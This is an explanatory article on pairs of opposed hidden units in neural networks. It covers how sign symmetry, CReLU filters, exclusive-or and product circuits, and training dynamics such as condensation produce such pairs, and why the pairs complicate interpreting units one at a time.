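# Complementary hidden units: pairs that respond oppositely to the same inputs, and why they make neural networks hard to interpret

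## What it means for two hidden units to be opposite

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns numbers describing an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into numbers describing an answer, such as the likelihood that the photograph shows a dog. It does this through layers of simple elements called hidden units, or neurons. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights a little at a time until the outputs fit a set of examples. Because nobody sets the units by hand, people have to work out what each one contributes after training. This work is called mechanistic interpretability.

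In some pairs of opposite hidden units, one unit's response rises on exactly the inputs where the other's falls. In others, the two units respond alike but push the output in opposite directions. Such pairs make it unreliable to study one unit at a time by finding the inputs that make it respond and then following its effect on the output. Depending on which properties are opposite, a unit that looks important by itself may have a partner that cancels its whole effect, or the pair may carry out a computation that neither unit shows alone.

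### A network with one hidden layer

The smallest network with any hidden units at all is enough for the definitions. Given an input x, which is a list of numbers, a network with n hidden units computes

y(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + vₙhₙ(x) + b, where hᵢ(x) = σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Each unit multiplies every input number by a weight and adds up the products, giving wᵢ·x. It then adds its own constant, the bias bᵢ, and passes the total through a fixed curve σ, the activation function. The result, hᵢ(x), is the unit's activation. The network multiplies each activation by another weight vᵢ, sums the results and adds an output bias b. If the network has several outputs, vᵢ is a list with one weight for each. In a deeper network, the sum feeds the next layer, which works the same way.

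The wᵢ are the unit's read weights and the vᵢ are its write weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) also describe the units of language models in terms of reading and writing in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Farrugia-Roberts (2023) calls the two kinds of weights "incoming" and "outgoing" in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*.

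Three activation functions matter here. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is a shifted and rescaled tanh that runs from 0 to 1, since sigmoid(z) = (1 + tanh(z/2))/2. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* to carry their results from one kind of network to the other. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns max(0, z), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

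Researchers mostly compare two lists of numbers, p and q, by treating them as vectors and computing their cosine similarity, which is p·q divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length doesn't affect the result, so (1, 2) and (−2, −4) have a cosine similarity of −1.

"Feature" is the loosest of these terms. It refers to a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the topic of a text. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a unit of information that recurs across contexts, and a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of the concept and has a causal bearing on it. A feature in this sense need not correspond to a single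 unit.

### Three places to look for opposition

Two units can be opposite in their activations over some set of inputs, in their read weights, or in their write weights. Units that are opposite in one of these ways are not necessarily opposite in the others.

A unit's write weights are independent of its read weights and activation, because they act only after the unit has computed its activation. Read weights and activations are more closely related. If two tanh units have exactly opposite read weights and biases, their activations are opposite on every input. If the biases aren't opposite, the activations are no longer exactly opposite. For example, the units tanh(z + 2) and tanh(−z + 2) have read weights with a cosine of −1, and one activation rises whenever the other falls, but at z = 0 both activations are about 0.96.

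Two units can also have opposite activations without having opposite read weights. Suppose a network has two inputs, and the second is always minus the first in the data set. If one unit reads only the first input and another reads only the second, their read weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles, but their activations are opposite on every example. On the input (1, 1), which is not in the data set, the two units have the same activation. Opposite activations are therefore always defined over a particular set of inputs.

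In *Indicators of hidden neuron functionality*, Gedeon (1995) concluded that the weight matrix was not sufficient to tell the functions of hidden units apart in a network that compressed images. He had been shrinking the network by removing the units whose behaviour differed least from that of others, and comparing their weights instead would have taken less computation.

### When signs cancel and when they reinforce

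For tanh units the combined effect of a pair comes down to a product of two signs. Suppose that the second unit's activation equals the first's up to a sign, h₂ = s·h₁, and that its write weight does too, v₂ = t·v₁, where s and t are each +1 or −1. Then the pair adds to the output

v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ = v₁h₁ + (t·v₁)(s·h₁) = (1 + st)·v₁h₁.

| Activations | Write weights | Joint contribution | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
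| alike (s = +1) | alike (t = +1) | 2v₁h₁ | reinforce |
| alike (s = +1) | opposite (t = −1) | 0 | cancel |
| opposite (s = −1) | alike (t = +1) | 0 | cancel |
| opposite (s = −1) | opposite (t = −1) | 2v₁h₁ | reinforce |

Two hidden units cancel if either their activations or their write weights are opposite, but reinforce each other if both are. For example, a unit with activation h₁ = 0.8 and write weight v₁ = 3 adds 2.4. A second unit with activation −0.8 subtracts 2.4 if its write weight is 3, but adds another 2.4 if its write weight is −3. So we can't tell from opposite activations alone whether the two contributions cancel or add up to double.

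In a tanh network, which of the two cancelling rows describes a pair is partly a matter of convention. Because tanh is odd, reversing the signs of a unit's read weights and bias reverses its activation, and reversing its write weights as well leaves its contribution unchanged. Bioli and colleagues treat this sign change, together with reordering the units, as the basic symmetry of tanh networks. Applying the sign change to the second unit of a pair with opposite activations and matching write weights gives a pair with matching activations and opposite write weights that computes the same function.

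The same symmetry explains the definition of redundancy that Bioli and colleagues take from a 1992 paper by Héctor Sussmann. Two tanh units are redundant if their read weights and biases agree up to a sign, whatever their write weights. All four rows of the table meet this definition. Farrugia-Roberts merges such a pair by removing one unit and adding its write weight to the other's if the read weights and biases are equal, or subtracting it if they are opposite. The remaining unit's write weight doubles to 2v₁ in the reinforcing rows and becomes zero in the cancelling rows, where the unit then contributes nothing.

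Sigmoid units follow the same rule, except that a constant is left over. Since sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z), two sigmoid units with pre-activations z and −z and the same write weight v contribute a total of v on every input. The output bias can absorb that constant, so the pair adds nothing that depends on the input. If the write weights are v and −v instead, the pair contributes v·tanh(z/2), which varies twice as much as either unit's contribution alone.

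In real pairs, the write weights seldom match in size, so cancellation leaves a remainder of (v₁ + s·v₂)h₁, which may be small or large. With several outputs, a pair can cancel on one and reinforce on another. For example, if two units have the same activation and write weights (1, 2) and (−1, 2), they cancel on the first output and double up on the second, although the cosine of the two lists is a positive 0.6. The activations seldom match exactly either. Farrugia-Roberts calls weight settings with exactly redundant units a vanishing minority of all possible settings, though training does not choose settings at random and may favour these. Near matches call for caution because large write weights magnify small differences. If two activations differ by 0.02 and their write weights are 100 and −100, the pair still changes the output by 2.

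### Why ReLU units behave differently

ReLU is not odd, and the sign rule fails for it. Let one unit read z and another read −z, with no bias beyond what z already includes. When z is 3 the activations are 3 and 0; when z is −3 they are 0 and 3. The two are never positive together, so neither is ever in a position to cancel the other. Their combined effect depends on the write weights in a new way:

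ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, and ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|.

With write weights p and q, a ReLU pair with opposite read weights contributes p·ReLU(z) + q·ReLU(−z), which equals ½(p − q)·z + ½(p + q)·|z|. If the write weights are opposite (q = −p), the pair contributes p·z, which is linear in z. If they are equal, it contributes p·|z|, a function that neither unit computes alone. The contribution is zero for every z only if p and q are both zero, whereas a tanh pair with opposite read weights and equal write weights always cancels.

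Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, shows that for networks with one hidden layer, the first identity is essentially the only nontrivial relation among ReLU units that yields a smooth function, and that it accounts for the only class of symmetries besides the obvious ones. A single ReLU unit can be rescaled by a positive factor (doubling the read weights and bias while halving the write weight), but its sign can't be reversed on its own, though a group of units can sometimes be reversed together. In Ramakrishnan's example, three units read x₁ + x₂ − 2, −x₁ − 1 and −x₂ − 1, each with a write weight of 1, and the output bias is −6. Reversing the signs of all three expressions and changing the output bias to −10 leaves the network's function unchanged. By the identity, each reversal changes the output by a linear term, and the parts in x₁ and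 x₂ sum to zero, leaving only a constant, which the new output bias accounts for.

ReLU units can still cancel when they have the same read weights and biases but opposite write weights. Units with opposite read weights can also cancel, except for a constant, if their biases keep both active. For example, ReLU(z + 5) and ReLU(−z + 5) are both active when z is between −5 and 5, and their activations sum to 10 over that range. If the data stay within the range, equal write weights make the pair's combined output constant, as they do for complementary sigmoid units.

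### Where the word "complementary" comes from

The term "complementary" comes from attempts to make networks smaller. In 1991, T. D. Gedeon and D. Harris presented a conference paper, *Network Reduction Techniques*, on finding hidden units that a trained network could do without. One of their criteria was distinctiveness. According to Caelli's *Neural Network Reduction*, they treated each unit's activations over all the training patterns as a vector, so 16 patterns gave each unit a vector of 16 numbers. The angle between two vectors measured how alike the units were. Sigmoid activations are never negative, which would limit the angles to between 0 and 90 degrees, so they first subtracted 0.5 from every activation. They called two units "similar" if the angle was small and "complementary" if it was close to 180 degrees, with a cutoff at 165, and they removed both units in a complementary pair.

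Caelli reproduces an example with six hidden units. Over the 16 patterns, unit 1 stays between 0.001 and 0.330 and unit 5 stays between 0.593 and 0.998. Measured from 0.5, the angle between them is 176.5 degrees. That angle is partly an effect of the reference point, since any unit that always stays below 0.5 will look opposed to any unit that always stays above it, even if their changes are unrelated. Units 1 and 5 really are opposed, because the correlation between their activations, which measures each unit from its own average, is about −0.99. The reference point matters more for units 2 and 5. Measured from 0.5, the angle between them is 100.8 degrees, which is close to a right angle and makes them seem unrelated. Measured from their averages, it is roughly 138 degrees, which shows a clear tendency to move in opposite directions.

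Later pruning work kept the terms "similar" and "complementary", and *Convolutional Neural Network with Pruning Method for Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2021) assigns them to pairs by the same kind of angle. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) also describes a unit by its outputs over a sample, and standardizes those outputs so that the comparison reflects the pattern of responses more than their size.

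As the table above shows, a complementary pair drops out of the output only if its two units have similar write weights. The output depends on the activations multiplied by those weights, so it isn't enough for the activations to sum to zero or a constant. The original reasoning leaves out this condition. Zuo, in *An Implement of Network Reduction Technique Using Distinctiveness of Hidden Neurons*, explains that a complementary pair tends to produce a "zero-sum output" and therefore has no effect on the network. But if the write weights are opposite, the pair that looks most dispensable from its activations contributes twice what one unit would.

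Zuo also tried the method on a layer of 1,568 ReLU activations and found similar pairs but no complementary ones. Zuo thinks this is probably because ReLU outputs are never negative. This is a limit of the measure, because with zero as the reference point, units that read z and −z are exactly 90 degrees apart even though their read weights are opposite. Measuring from the averages only partly fixes this. If z follows a bell curve centred on zero, the correlation between ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) is about −0.47, whereas exact opposites would have a correlation of −1.

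People also use "complementary" more loosely, for two units that respond to the same inputs and push the output in opposite directions. For tanh units, the sign symmetry converts one kind of pair into the other, which may be why confusing them does little harm, but for ReLU units the two kinds are distinct. Here, complementary units are two units whose activations, measured from their averages, are opposite on the same inputs. A cancelling pair is two units whose contributions to the next layer largely cancel, typically because they are active together and have opposite write weights. "Opposed units" is the general term, and should be used with a note of whether the opposition is in the activations, the read weights or the write weights.

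### Duplicates and units with several features

Duplicates, shown in the top row of the table, are units with the same activations whose write weights point the same way. They are redundant but not opposed. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability methods, distinguishes prunable neurons, which one can delete, from redundant neurons, which one can remove by adjusting the weights around them. A duplicate with sizeable write weights is redundant in this sense, because deleting one of two identical units halves their joint contribution unless the other's write weight doubles.

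A polysemantic neuron is a unit that responds to several features. Barez and colleagues count a unit as polysemantic only if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour on both concepts. A unit that responds to dogs and to the colour red would qualify if both responses affected the output. Polysemanticity is a property of one unit and can occur without opposition, which is a relation between two units. Opposite units also need not be polysemantic.

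Cosine similarity can also mislead here because researchers use it to compare weights within a single unit. Gerstner and Schütze compared the read and write weights of individual units in 12 language models. A cosine near 1 means the unit adds more of the direction it detects, which they call enrichment, and a cosine near −1 means the unit removes that direction, which they call depletion. A score of −1 on this measure doesn't show whether any other unit opposes the one being measured.

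## Computations that need two opposed units

In many opposed pairs, the two units together compute something that neither could compute alone, so they are not redundant. The simplest case comes from the ReLU activation function, which discards every negative value.

### Carrying a signed quantity

A ReLU unit can compare the two sides of a small image patch by computing z, the brightness on the left minus the brightness on the right. If the left side measures 0.9 and the right side 0.2, z and the activation are both 0.7. Swapping the sides makes z equal to −0.7 and the activation 0. A uniformly grey patch also gives an activation of 0, so the next layer receives the same value from this unit for a reversed edge as for no edge.

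A second unit with the opposite read weights solves the problem. Its activation is 0.7 for the swapped patch and 0 for the other two, so the two units' activations together determine z. By the ReLU identities given earlier, the next layer can subtract one activation from the other to recover z, or add them to get |z|, the strength of the edge regardless of which side is brighter.

A single unit can also carry a signed quantity if its bias is large enough. For example, if z always lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z + 1) equals z + 1, and the output bias can subtract the 1. But this unit is linear over the data, so no write weight can extract |z| from it, whereas the pair can supply either z or |z|.

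### Opposite filters in image networks

Trained image networks contain many pairs of this kind. A convolutional network applies the same small set of read weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) examined the filters of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. They scaled each filter to length 1 and matched it to the filter in the same layer with the lowest cosine similarity to it. The lowest of many similarities tends to be negative even among random filters, so they repeated the procedure with random weights for comparison.

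In AlexNet's first layer, the similarities of the matched filters were centred well below zero, while those of the random filters were only slightly below it. Many first-layer filters detect stripes or edges, and the matched filter typically had light and dark reversed, which Shang and colleagues call the opposite phase. In deeper layers, the similarities moved gradually towards zero. The matching didn't have to be mutual, and several filters could share the same near-opposite, so the result is evidence for groups as well as pairs.

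Shang and colleagues conjectured that the early layers learn both phases because ReLU would otherwise erase one of them. They built the pairing into the architecture with concatenated ReLU (CReLU), which turns each filter's result z into two activations, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). If training had been producing opposite filters to recover the lost phase, it should stop producing them with CReLU. In a CReLU network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, the filter similarities in the first four layers matched those of random filters. This is better evidence for the conjecture than the original histograms, because the pairs disappeared once CReLU preserved both phases.

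CReLU also improved accuracy. The table gives average test error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 categories.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.4 million | 10.20% | 38.52% |
| ReLU, twice the filters | 5.6 million | 9.87% | 36.73% |
| Absolute value | 1.4 million | 10.26% | 37.24% |
| CReLU | 2.8 million | 9.39% | 33.76% |
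| CReLU, half the filters | 0.7 million | 9.44% | 36.20% |

The half-size CReLU network has as many activations as the ReLU network but half the parameters, and it made fewer errors on both collections. Recovering the lost phase may explain only part of this improvement. On CIFAR-10, the CReLU networks fitted their training images less closely than the ReLU network but made fewer errors on new images, and Shang and colleagues suggest that CReLU also helps prevent overfitting.

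On ImageNet, using CReLU in the first four layers cut the error from 41.81% to 39.82%. The error was 39.97% when CReLU was extended to seven layers and 40.15% with nine. The differences between these three versions are small, but they fit the finding that opposite filters become rarer with depth.

The absolute-value network, which keeps |z| but discards the sign, did worse than CReLU. The write weights in the ImageNet CReLU network also suggest that the sign matters. The next layer would receive only |z| if a filter's two phases had identical write weights, and only z if the weights were exactly opposite. Shang and colleagues found that the correlation between the two phases' weights averaged between 0.13 and 0.46, depending on the layer, compared with 0.08 to 0.17 for unmatched activations. So the next layer generally receives a mixture of z and |z|.

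Later work supports the finding for first layers. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) catalogued the early units of another image classifier. They report that its Gabor filters, which detect striped patterns and edges, almost always come in pairs with negated weights, and that the same holds in other vision models. They also found that some units in the next layer add the outputs of both filters in a pair, and so respond to an edge whichever side is dark, much like the |z| combination above.

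The evidence for deeper layers is less direct. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) studied newer networks with depthwise filters, each of which reads a single channel (the output of one filter in the previous layer). They grouped more than a million filters of each size by shape. Most fell into a few clusters, which came in mirrored versions, such as a bright centre with a dark surround and the reverse. These clusters appeared at every depth, whereas ordinary convolutional filters showed no visible structure across layers. But two depthwise filters with mirrored shapes may read different channels, so their activations needn't be opposite. The findings therefore don't establish that opposed units are common in these networks.

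Researchers have since also used CReLU in networks that gradually lose the ability to learn as they train on a long series of tasks. A ReLU unit that never activates stops learning, whereas one of a CReLU filter's two activations is positive unless z is exactly zero. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that CReLU reduced this loss in an agent that cycled through Atari games. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023), networks with CReLU performed well on four of five test problems but lost all ability to learn on the fifth. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) includes the half-size version as a baseline. These experiments test the benefits of supplying both phases, not whether ordinary training produces them.

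### Thresholds and intervals

Two units can also have the same read weights but different biases, so that one becomes active at a higher input value than the other. If their write weights are opposite, the pair can respond to a middle range of values but not to values above or below it.

The standard example is exclusive-or, a function of two binary inputs that returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the inputs can compute it, and the best linear fit returns 0.5 for every input. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, gives a solution with two ReLU units:

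h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When the inputs sum to 1 or less, only h₁ is active, and the output rises with it. Above 1, h₂ lowers the output twice as fast as h₁ raises it. When both inputs are 1, h₁ contributes 2 and h₂ contributes −2, which cancel.

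The network needs both units, although by most measures they look like a cancelling pair. Their read weights are identical, their activations have a correlation of about 0.82 over the four inputs, and their write weights have opposite signs. Deleting both units makes the output 0 for every input. Replacing both activations with their averages gives a constant 0.5, which is no better than the linear fit. One unit can't replace the other either. If we ignored the difference in bias and merged them by adding their write weights, the output would be −h₁, or 0, −1, −1 and −2 for the four inputs in order.

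Deleting one unit at a time gives confusing results. Without h₂ the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and without h₁ they are 0, 0, 0 and −2. The mean squared error is 1 without h₂ and 1.5 without h₁, but only 0.5 without both. Someone going by the error alone might conclude that the pair matters less than either unit, even though the two units together perform the whole computation.

The same arrangement works for continuous inputs. As the sum s = x₁ + x₂ increases, the output rises from 0 at s = 0 to 1 at s = 1, then returns to 0 at s = 2. Beyond that it turns negative, unless a third unit, ReLU(s − 2), with a write weight of 1 keeps it at zero. With only the first two units, and write weights of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and −2, the output rises to 1 and stays there, which makes a threshold.

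Sigmoid units can mark out an interval with equal and opposite write weights. The difference sigmoid(10(s − 0.5)) − sigmoid(10(s − 1.5)) is about 0.007 at s = 0, 0.987 at s = 1 and 0.007 at s = 2, so it also computes exclusive-or to a close approximation. (When the two thresholds are very close together, a difference of this kind approximates a derivative.)

The textbook's solution was worked out by hand, so it shows only that such a pair can be useful. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville note that gradient descent, the standard training method, could reach this solution but would usually find a less tidy one.

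### Products

Multiplication is another operation that a weighted sum can't perform, and opposition makes it possible through a piece of school algebra. Expanding two squares gives

(u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v² and (u − v)² = u² − 2uv + v².

Subtracting the second from the first removes u² and v² and leaves

(u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv.

For u = 3 and v = 2, (u + v)² − (u − v)² is 25 − 1 = 24, which is four times uv. If hidden units squared their inputs, two of them would be enough to multiply any two numbers. One would read u + v and have a write weight of ¼, and the other would read u − v and have a write weight of −¼.

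Ordinary units don't square their inputs, but smooth ones have curvature, which is nearly as good. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, use the fact that any smooth activation function is close to a short polynomial near zero:

σ(z) ≈ σ₀ + σ₁z + ½σ₂z²,

where σ₀, σ₁ and σ₂ are the function's value, slope and curvature at zero. Adding a unit that reads −z cancels the slope term, so that σ(z) + σ(−z) ≈ 2σ₀ + σ₂z². A pair with opposite read weights and equal write weights therefore computes a square, plus a constant. Taking one such pair for u + v and subtracting another for u − v removes the constant too, and dividing by 4σ₂ leaves the product:

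uv ≈ [σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(−u + v)] / 4σ₂.

Multiplying two numbers this way takes four units, arranged in two pairs. The units within each pair have opposite read weights, and the two pairs have opposite write weights. Lin and colleagues also show that a single hidden layer generally needs at least 2ⁿ units to multiply n numbers, so four is the minimum for two numbers unless the units compute exact squares. The activation function must have nonzero curvature where the units operate. Sigmoid and tanh have zero curvature at the origin, so units that use them need a bias that moves them to a curved part of the function.

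The approximation is good only for small inputs. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU given by ln(1 + eᶻ), has curvature ¼ at zero, so the divisor is 1. For u = 3 and v = 2, the four softplus units give 3.39, far from the true product, 6. Multiplying the inputs by a small number λ and the output by 1/λ² reduces the error, which approaches zero as λ does. With λ = 0.1 the result is 5.94, and with λ = 0.01 it is 5.999.

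Accuracy requires large contributions that nearly cancel. At λ = 0.1 the write weights are 100 and −100, and the four units contribute 97.4, 47.4, −74.4 and −64.4, which add up to about 5.9. Deleting any one of them changes the output by more than seven times the correct answer. Smaller values of λ make the contributions even larger. Lin and colleagues point out that practical training can't reach arbitrarily large weights, though a λ of about 0.1 already works reasonably well.

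ReLU has no curvature to exploit, so ReLU networks approximate a product with several layers. *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017) uses a related identity, uv = ½((u + v)² − u² − v²), with an approximate squaring network for each term. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) combines three squaring networks in the same way, with write weights of ½, −½ and −½. The exclusive-or pair turns out to be useful for the squaring itself. Given an input of 2x, it computes a tent-shaped function g(x) that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, and over that range

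x² = x − g(x)/4 − g(g(x))/16 − …,

where each further term applies g once more and divides by a further 4. At x = 0.25, for example, the first three terms are 0.25, −0.125 and −0.0625, and they add up to exactly 0.0625.

If the inputs can only be 1 or −1, four ReLU units in a single layer are enough to multiply them. With ReLU in place of σ, the four-unit formula's numerator becomes |u + v| − |u − v|, which equals 2uv for such inputs. Glasgow (2023) proves in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that training finds this arrangement. The inputs in the theorem are long lists of 1s and −1s, and the correct output is −x₁x₂, the exclusive-or of the first two entries. Starting from random weights, units with positive write weights come to read mainly x₁ − x₂ or its negative, and units with negative write weights come to read x₁ + x₂ or its negative. The number of examples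 needed grows only slightly faster than the length of the list. The theorem covers one idealized task, but it uses a standard training method that adjusts both layers together.

### Whether either unit has a meaning alone

The two edge units are easy to describe separately, because one responds when the left side is brighter and the other when the right side is. Shang and colleagues found weakly correlated write weights, which suggests that later layers use the two phases partly as separate features. Labelling each unit separately loses little here, as long as nobody takes a zero from one of them to mean there is no edge.

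The exclusive-or units can also be described accurately one at a time. Unit h₁ counts the inputs that are 1, and h₂ is active only when both are 1, but neither description includes exclusive-or. Because h₁ is most active when both inputs are 1 and has a positive write weight, someone studying it alone would expect the network's output to be highest in that case, but it is 0.

A softplus unit in the product network is the hardest to interpret. The product comes entirely from small departures from a straight line, which become visible only when the other three units cancel the rest. In the example with λ = 0.1, the activation of the unit that receives u + v ranges from 0.47 to 0.97 for scaled sums between −0.5 and 0.5, but it stays within about 0.03 of a straight line, so the unit looks like it computes a sum.

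The wiring alone doesn't cause that difficulty. Glasgow's ReLU units have the same pattern of read and write weights, but on inputs of 1 and −1 each one is active for only one of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂. For instance, a unit that reads x₁ − x₂ responds only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, and we can describe it fully without looking at the other three units.

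## How training produces opposed pairs

Training can produce opposed pairs in at least three ways. A tanh unit may end training with all its signs reversed because of its random initial weights. A network with more units than it needs can hold several copies of one unit, with write weights of opposite sign. And two nearly identical units can acquire large opposite write weights because the small difference between their activations is useful. The network can do without at least one of the units in the first two cases, but it needs both in the third.

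To keep the formulas short, we treat the bias as an extra read weight on an input that always equals 1, so w·x includes it.

### Reversed signs in tanh units

Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), v·tanh(w·x) and (−v)·tanh(−w·x) are the same function. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) attribute a significant part of the redundancy in modern networks to symmetries, which are changes to the weights that don't change the network's function. Sussmann proved in 1992 that for almost all weight settings of a tanh network with one hidden layer, the only such changes are reordering the units and reversing their signs. In *Computational Complexity of Detecting Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Neural Network Parameters*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) describes the exceptions, which are networks where some unit has a write weight of zero, depends only on its bias, or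 forms a redundant pair with another unit.

Training normally starts from weights drawn at random from a distribution that is symmetric about zero, so a unit is as likely to start with read weights −w and write weights −v as with w and v. If we reverse one unit's signs at the start of a training run, the network still computes the same function, and every later update to that unit is also reversed. The run therefore ends with the same function and the unit's signs still reversed. This means that two tanh units that learn the same thing are equally likely to end up with similar or opposite read weights. If their read weights are opposite, so are their write weights, so the units reinforce each other and one of them is redundant.

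Unlike a tanh unit, a ReLU unit computes a different function when the signs of its incoming and write weights are all reversed. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) trained "student" networks to reproduce the outputs of fixed "teacher" networks. When each network had a single ReLU unit, students whose write weight started with the opposite sign to the teacher's never matched the teacher. A tanh student that starts this way has a second solution available, in which its incoming and write weights all have the opposite signs to the teacher's.

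### Why units come to share a direction

The coin toss matters only if units learn the same thing, and under some conditions many do. In *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) use the term condensation for the tendency of units in the same layer to form groups with similar outputs during training. In one experiment, they trained a network of 1,000 tanh units to fit the function tanh(x), which a single unit can compute. By the end of training, the units had gathered along two opposite directions, and smaller initial weights made them gather more tightly.

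A short calculation shows where the two directions come from. If all the weights start out tiny, tanh(w·x) is almost exactly w·x, and a unit contributes v(w·x). The network's output is close to zero, so the error it has to correct is simply the target y. Let m be the average of y·x over the training examples, a fixed vector. Gradient descent on the squared error then changes the unit's weights at the rates

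dw/dt = v·m, dv/dt = w·m,

up to a constant factor. Only the part of w that lies along m grows. Calling that part u, we get du/dt = |m|v and dv/dt = |m|u, where |m| is the length of m. Adding and subtracting the two equations shows that u + v grows exponentially while u − v shrinks, so u and v soon become nearly equal, with the sign that u + v had at the start. A unit with a positive start ends up reading along m with a positive write weight. A unit with a negative start ends up reading along −m with a negative write weight, which makes the two a reinforcing pair.

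With other activation functions, units can condense onto more directions. Let p be the power of the first nonconstant term in the activation function's polynomial expansion around zero. Experiments suggest that units condense onto at most 2p directions early in training. For tanh, p is 1, which gives one opposite pair. For z·tanh(z), which behaves like z² near zero, p is 2, and a network of 100 such units fitting sin(x) condensed onto two opposite pairs. This function has the same value at z and −z, so two units with exactly opposite read weights have identical activations. The theory behind the 2p limit covers only two cases, p = 1 and networks with a single input.

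Xu, Zhang and Zhou also trained a small convolutional network with 32 tanh filters on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. By the time it classified every training image correctly, its filters had converged towards two opposite directions, and the effect was stronger in the filters' outputs than in their weights. In ResNet-18, a larger ReLU network trained on ImageNet, the last convolutional layer had clearly condensed, but the first had condensed much less. Shang and colleagues found the reverse trend in AlexNet, where opposite filters were most common in the first layer. The networks differ, but the contrast suggests that opposite filters in the early layers of vision networks are not a by-product of condensation.

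Starting from tiny weights promotes condensation but makes the early part of training much slower. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, also promotes condensation, even when the weights start at an ordinary size. This is probably because the remaining units have to make up for the missing ones, which favours units that can replace each other. Xu and colleagues describe condensation as a tendency that depends on the settings, and don't expect every network to reach the extreme form.

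The activation function affects how redundant a condensed group is. ReLU units that read the same direction have proportional activations, so one unit can replace them all exactly. For tanh units, the read weights must also have the same length. The read weights of tanh(2z) and tanh(z) have a cosine of 1, and for small z, tanh(2z) is almost exactly twice tanh(z). With write weights of 1 and −2, the two units nearly cancel, leaving about −2z³, which neither unit can produce alone. Their combined output is only −0.002 at z = 0.1 but −0.56 at z = 1. A group of tanh units can therefore be redundant when its inputs are small but no longer redundant once the weights have grown.

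### Weight decay and the direction of ReLU units

Many training procedures include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which pulls every weight towards zero. Xu, Lin and colleagues found in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) that weight decay makes ReLU units condense even when their initial weights are large. When they fitted four data points with 200 ReLU units, the error on the data reached its minimum at epoch 447 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while the units still pointed in all directions. The units then shrank until their sizes levelled off at around epoch 16,000, and by epoch 80,000 they had gathered into tight groups.

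Weight decay prevents the network from removing a small error, and this error steers the units. For any direction of read weights, we can measure how the error correlates with the activation of a unit that reads in that direction. A strong negative correlation means the network's output is too low where such a unit is active, and a strong positive one means it is too high. Units with positive write weights turn towards directions where the correlation is most negative, and units with negative write weights turn towards directions where it is most positive. Two ReLU units with opposite write weights therefore don't condense onto the same direction. This process produces redundant duplicates that push the output the same way, and tends to separate cancelling pairs.

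It can still leave a useful opposed pair. The target function in the experiment was 0.2·ReLU(x − ⅓) + 0.2·ReLU(−x − ⅓), which is zero in the middle and rises on both sides. The trained network approximated it with two groups of units, one for each side. The units within each group are interchangeable, but the network needs both groups, which have opposite read weights.

### Copies with opposite write weights

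Duplication is a separate route to opposed write weights, and works for any activation function. Take a trained network and replace one of its units, with write weight v, by two copies that have the same read weights and the write weights γv and (1 − γ)v. The two write weights add up to v for any number γ, so the network computes the same function. With v = 1:

| γ | First write weight | Second write weight | Sum | Sum of squares |
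|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose two copies of a hidden unit split its outgoing weight v into av and (1 − a)v. When a is between 0 and 1, both weights have the same sign and the copies' contributions add. When a is outside that range, the weights have opposite signs and the contributions partly cancel. Either copy is redundant because the other could carry the full weight v alone.

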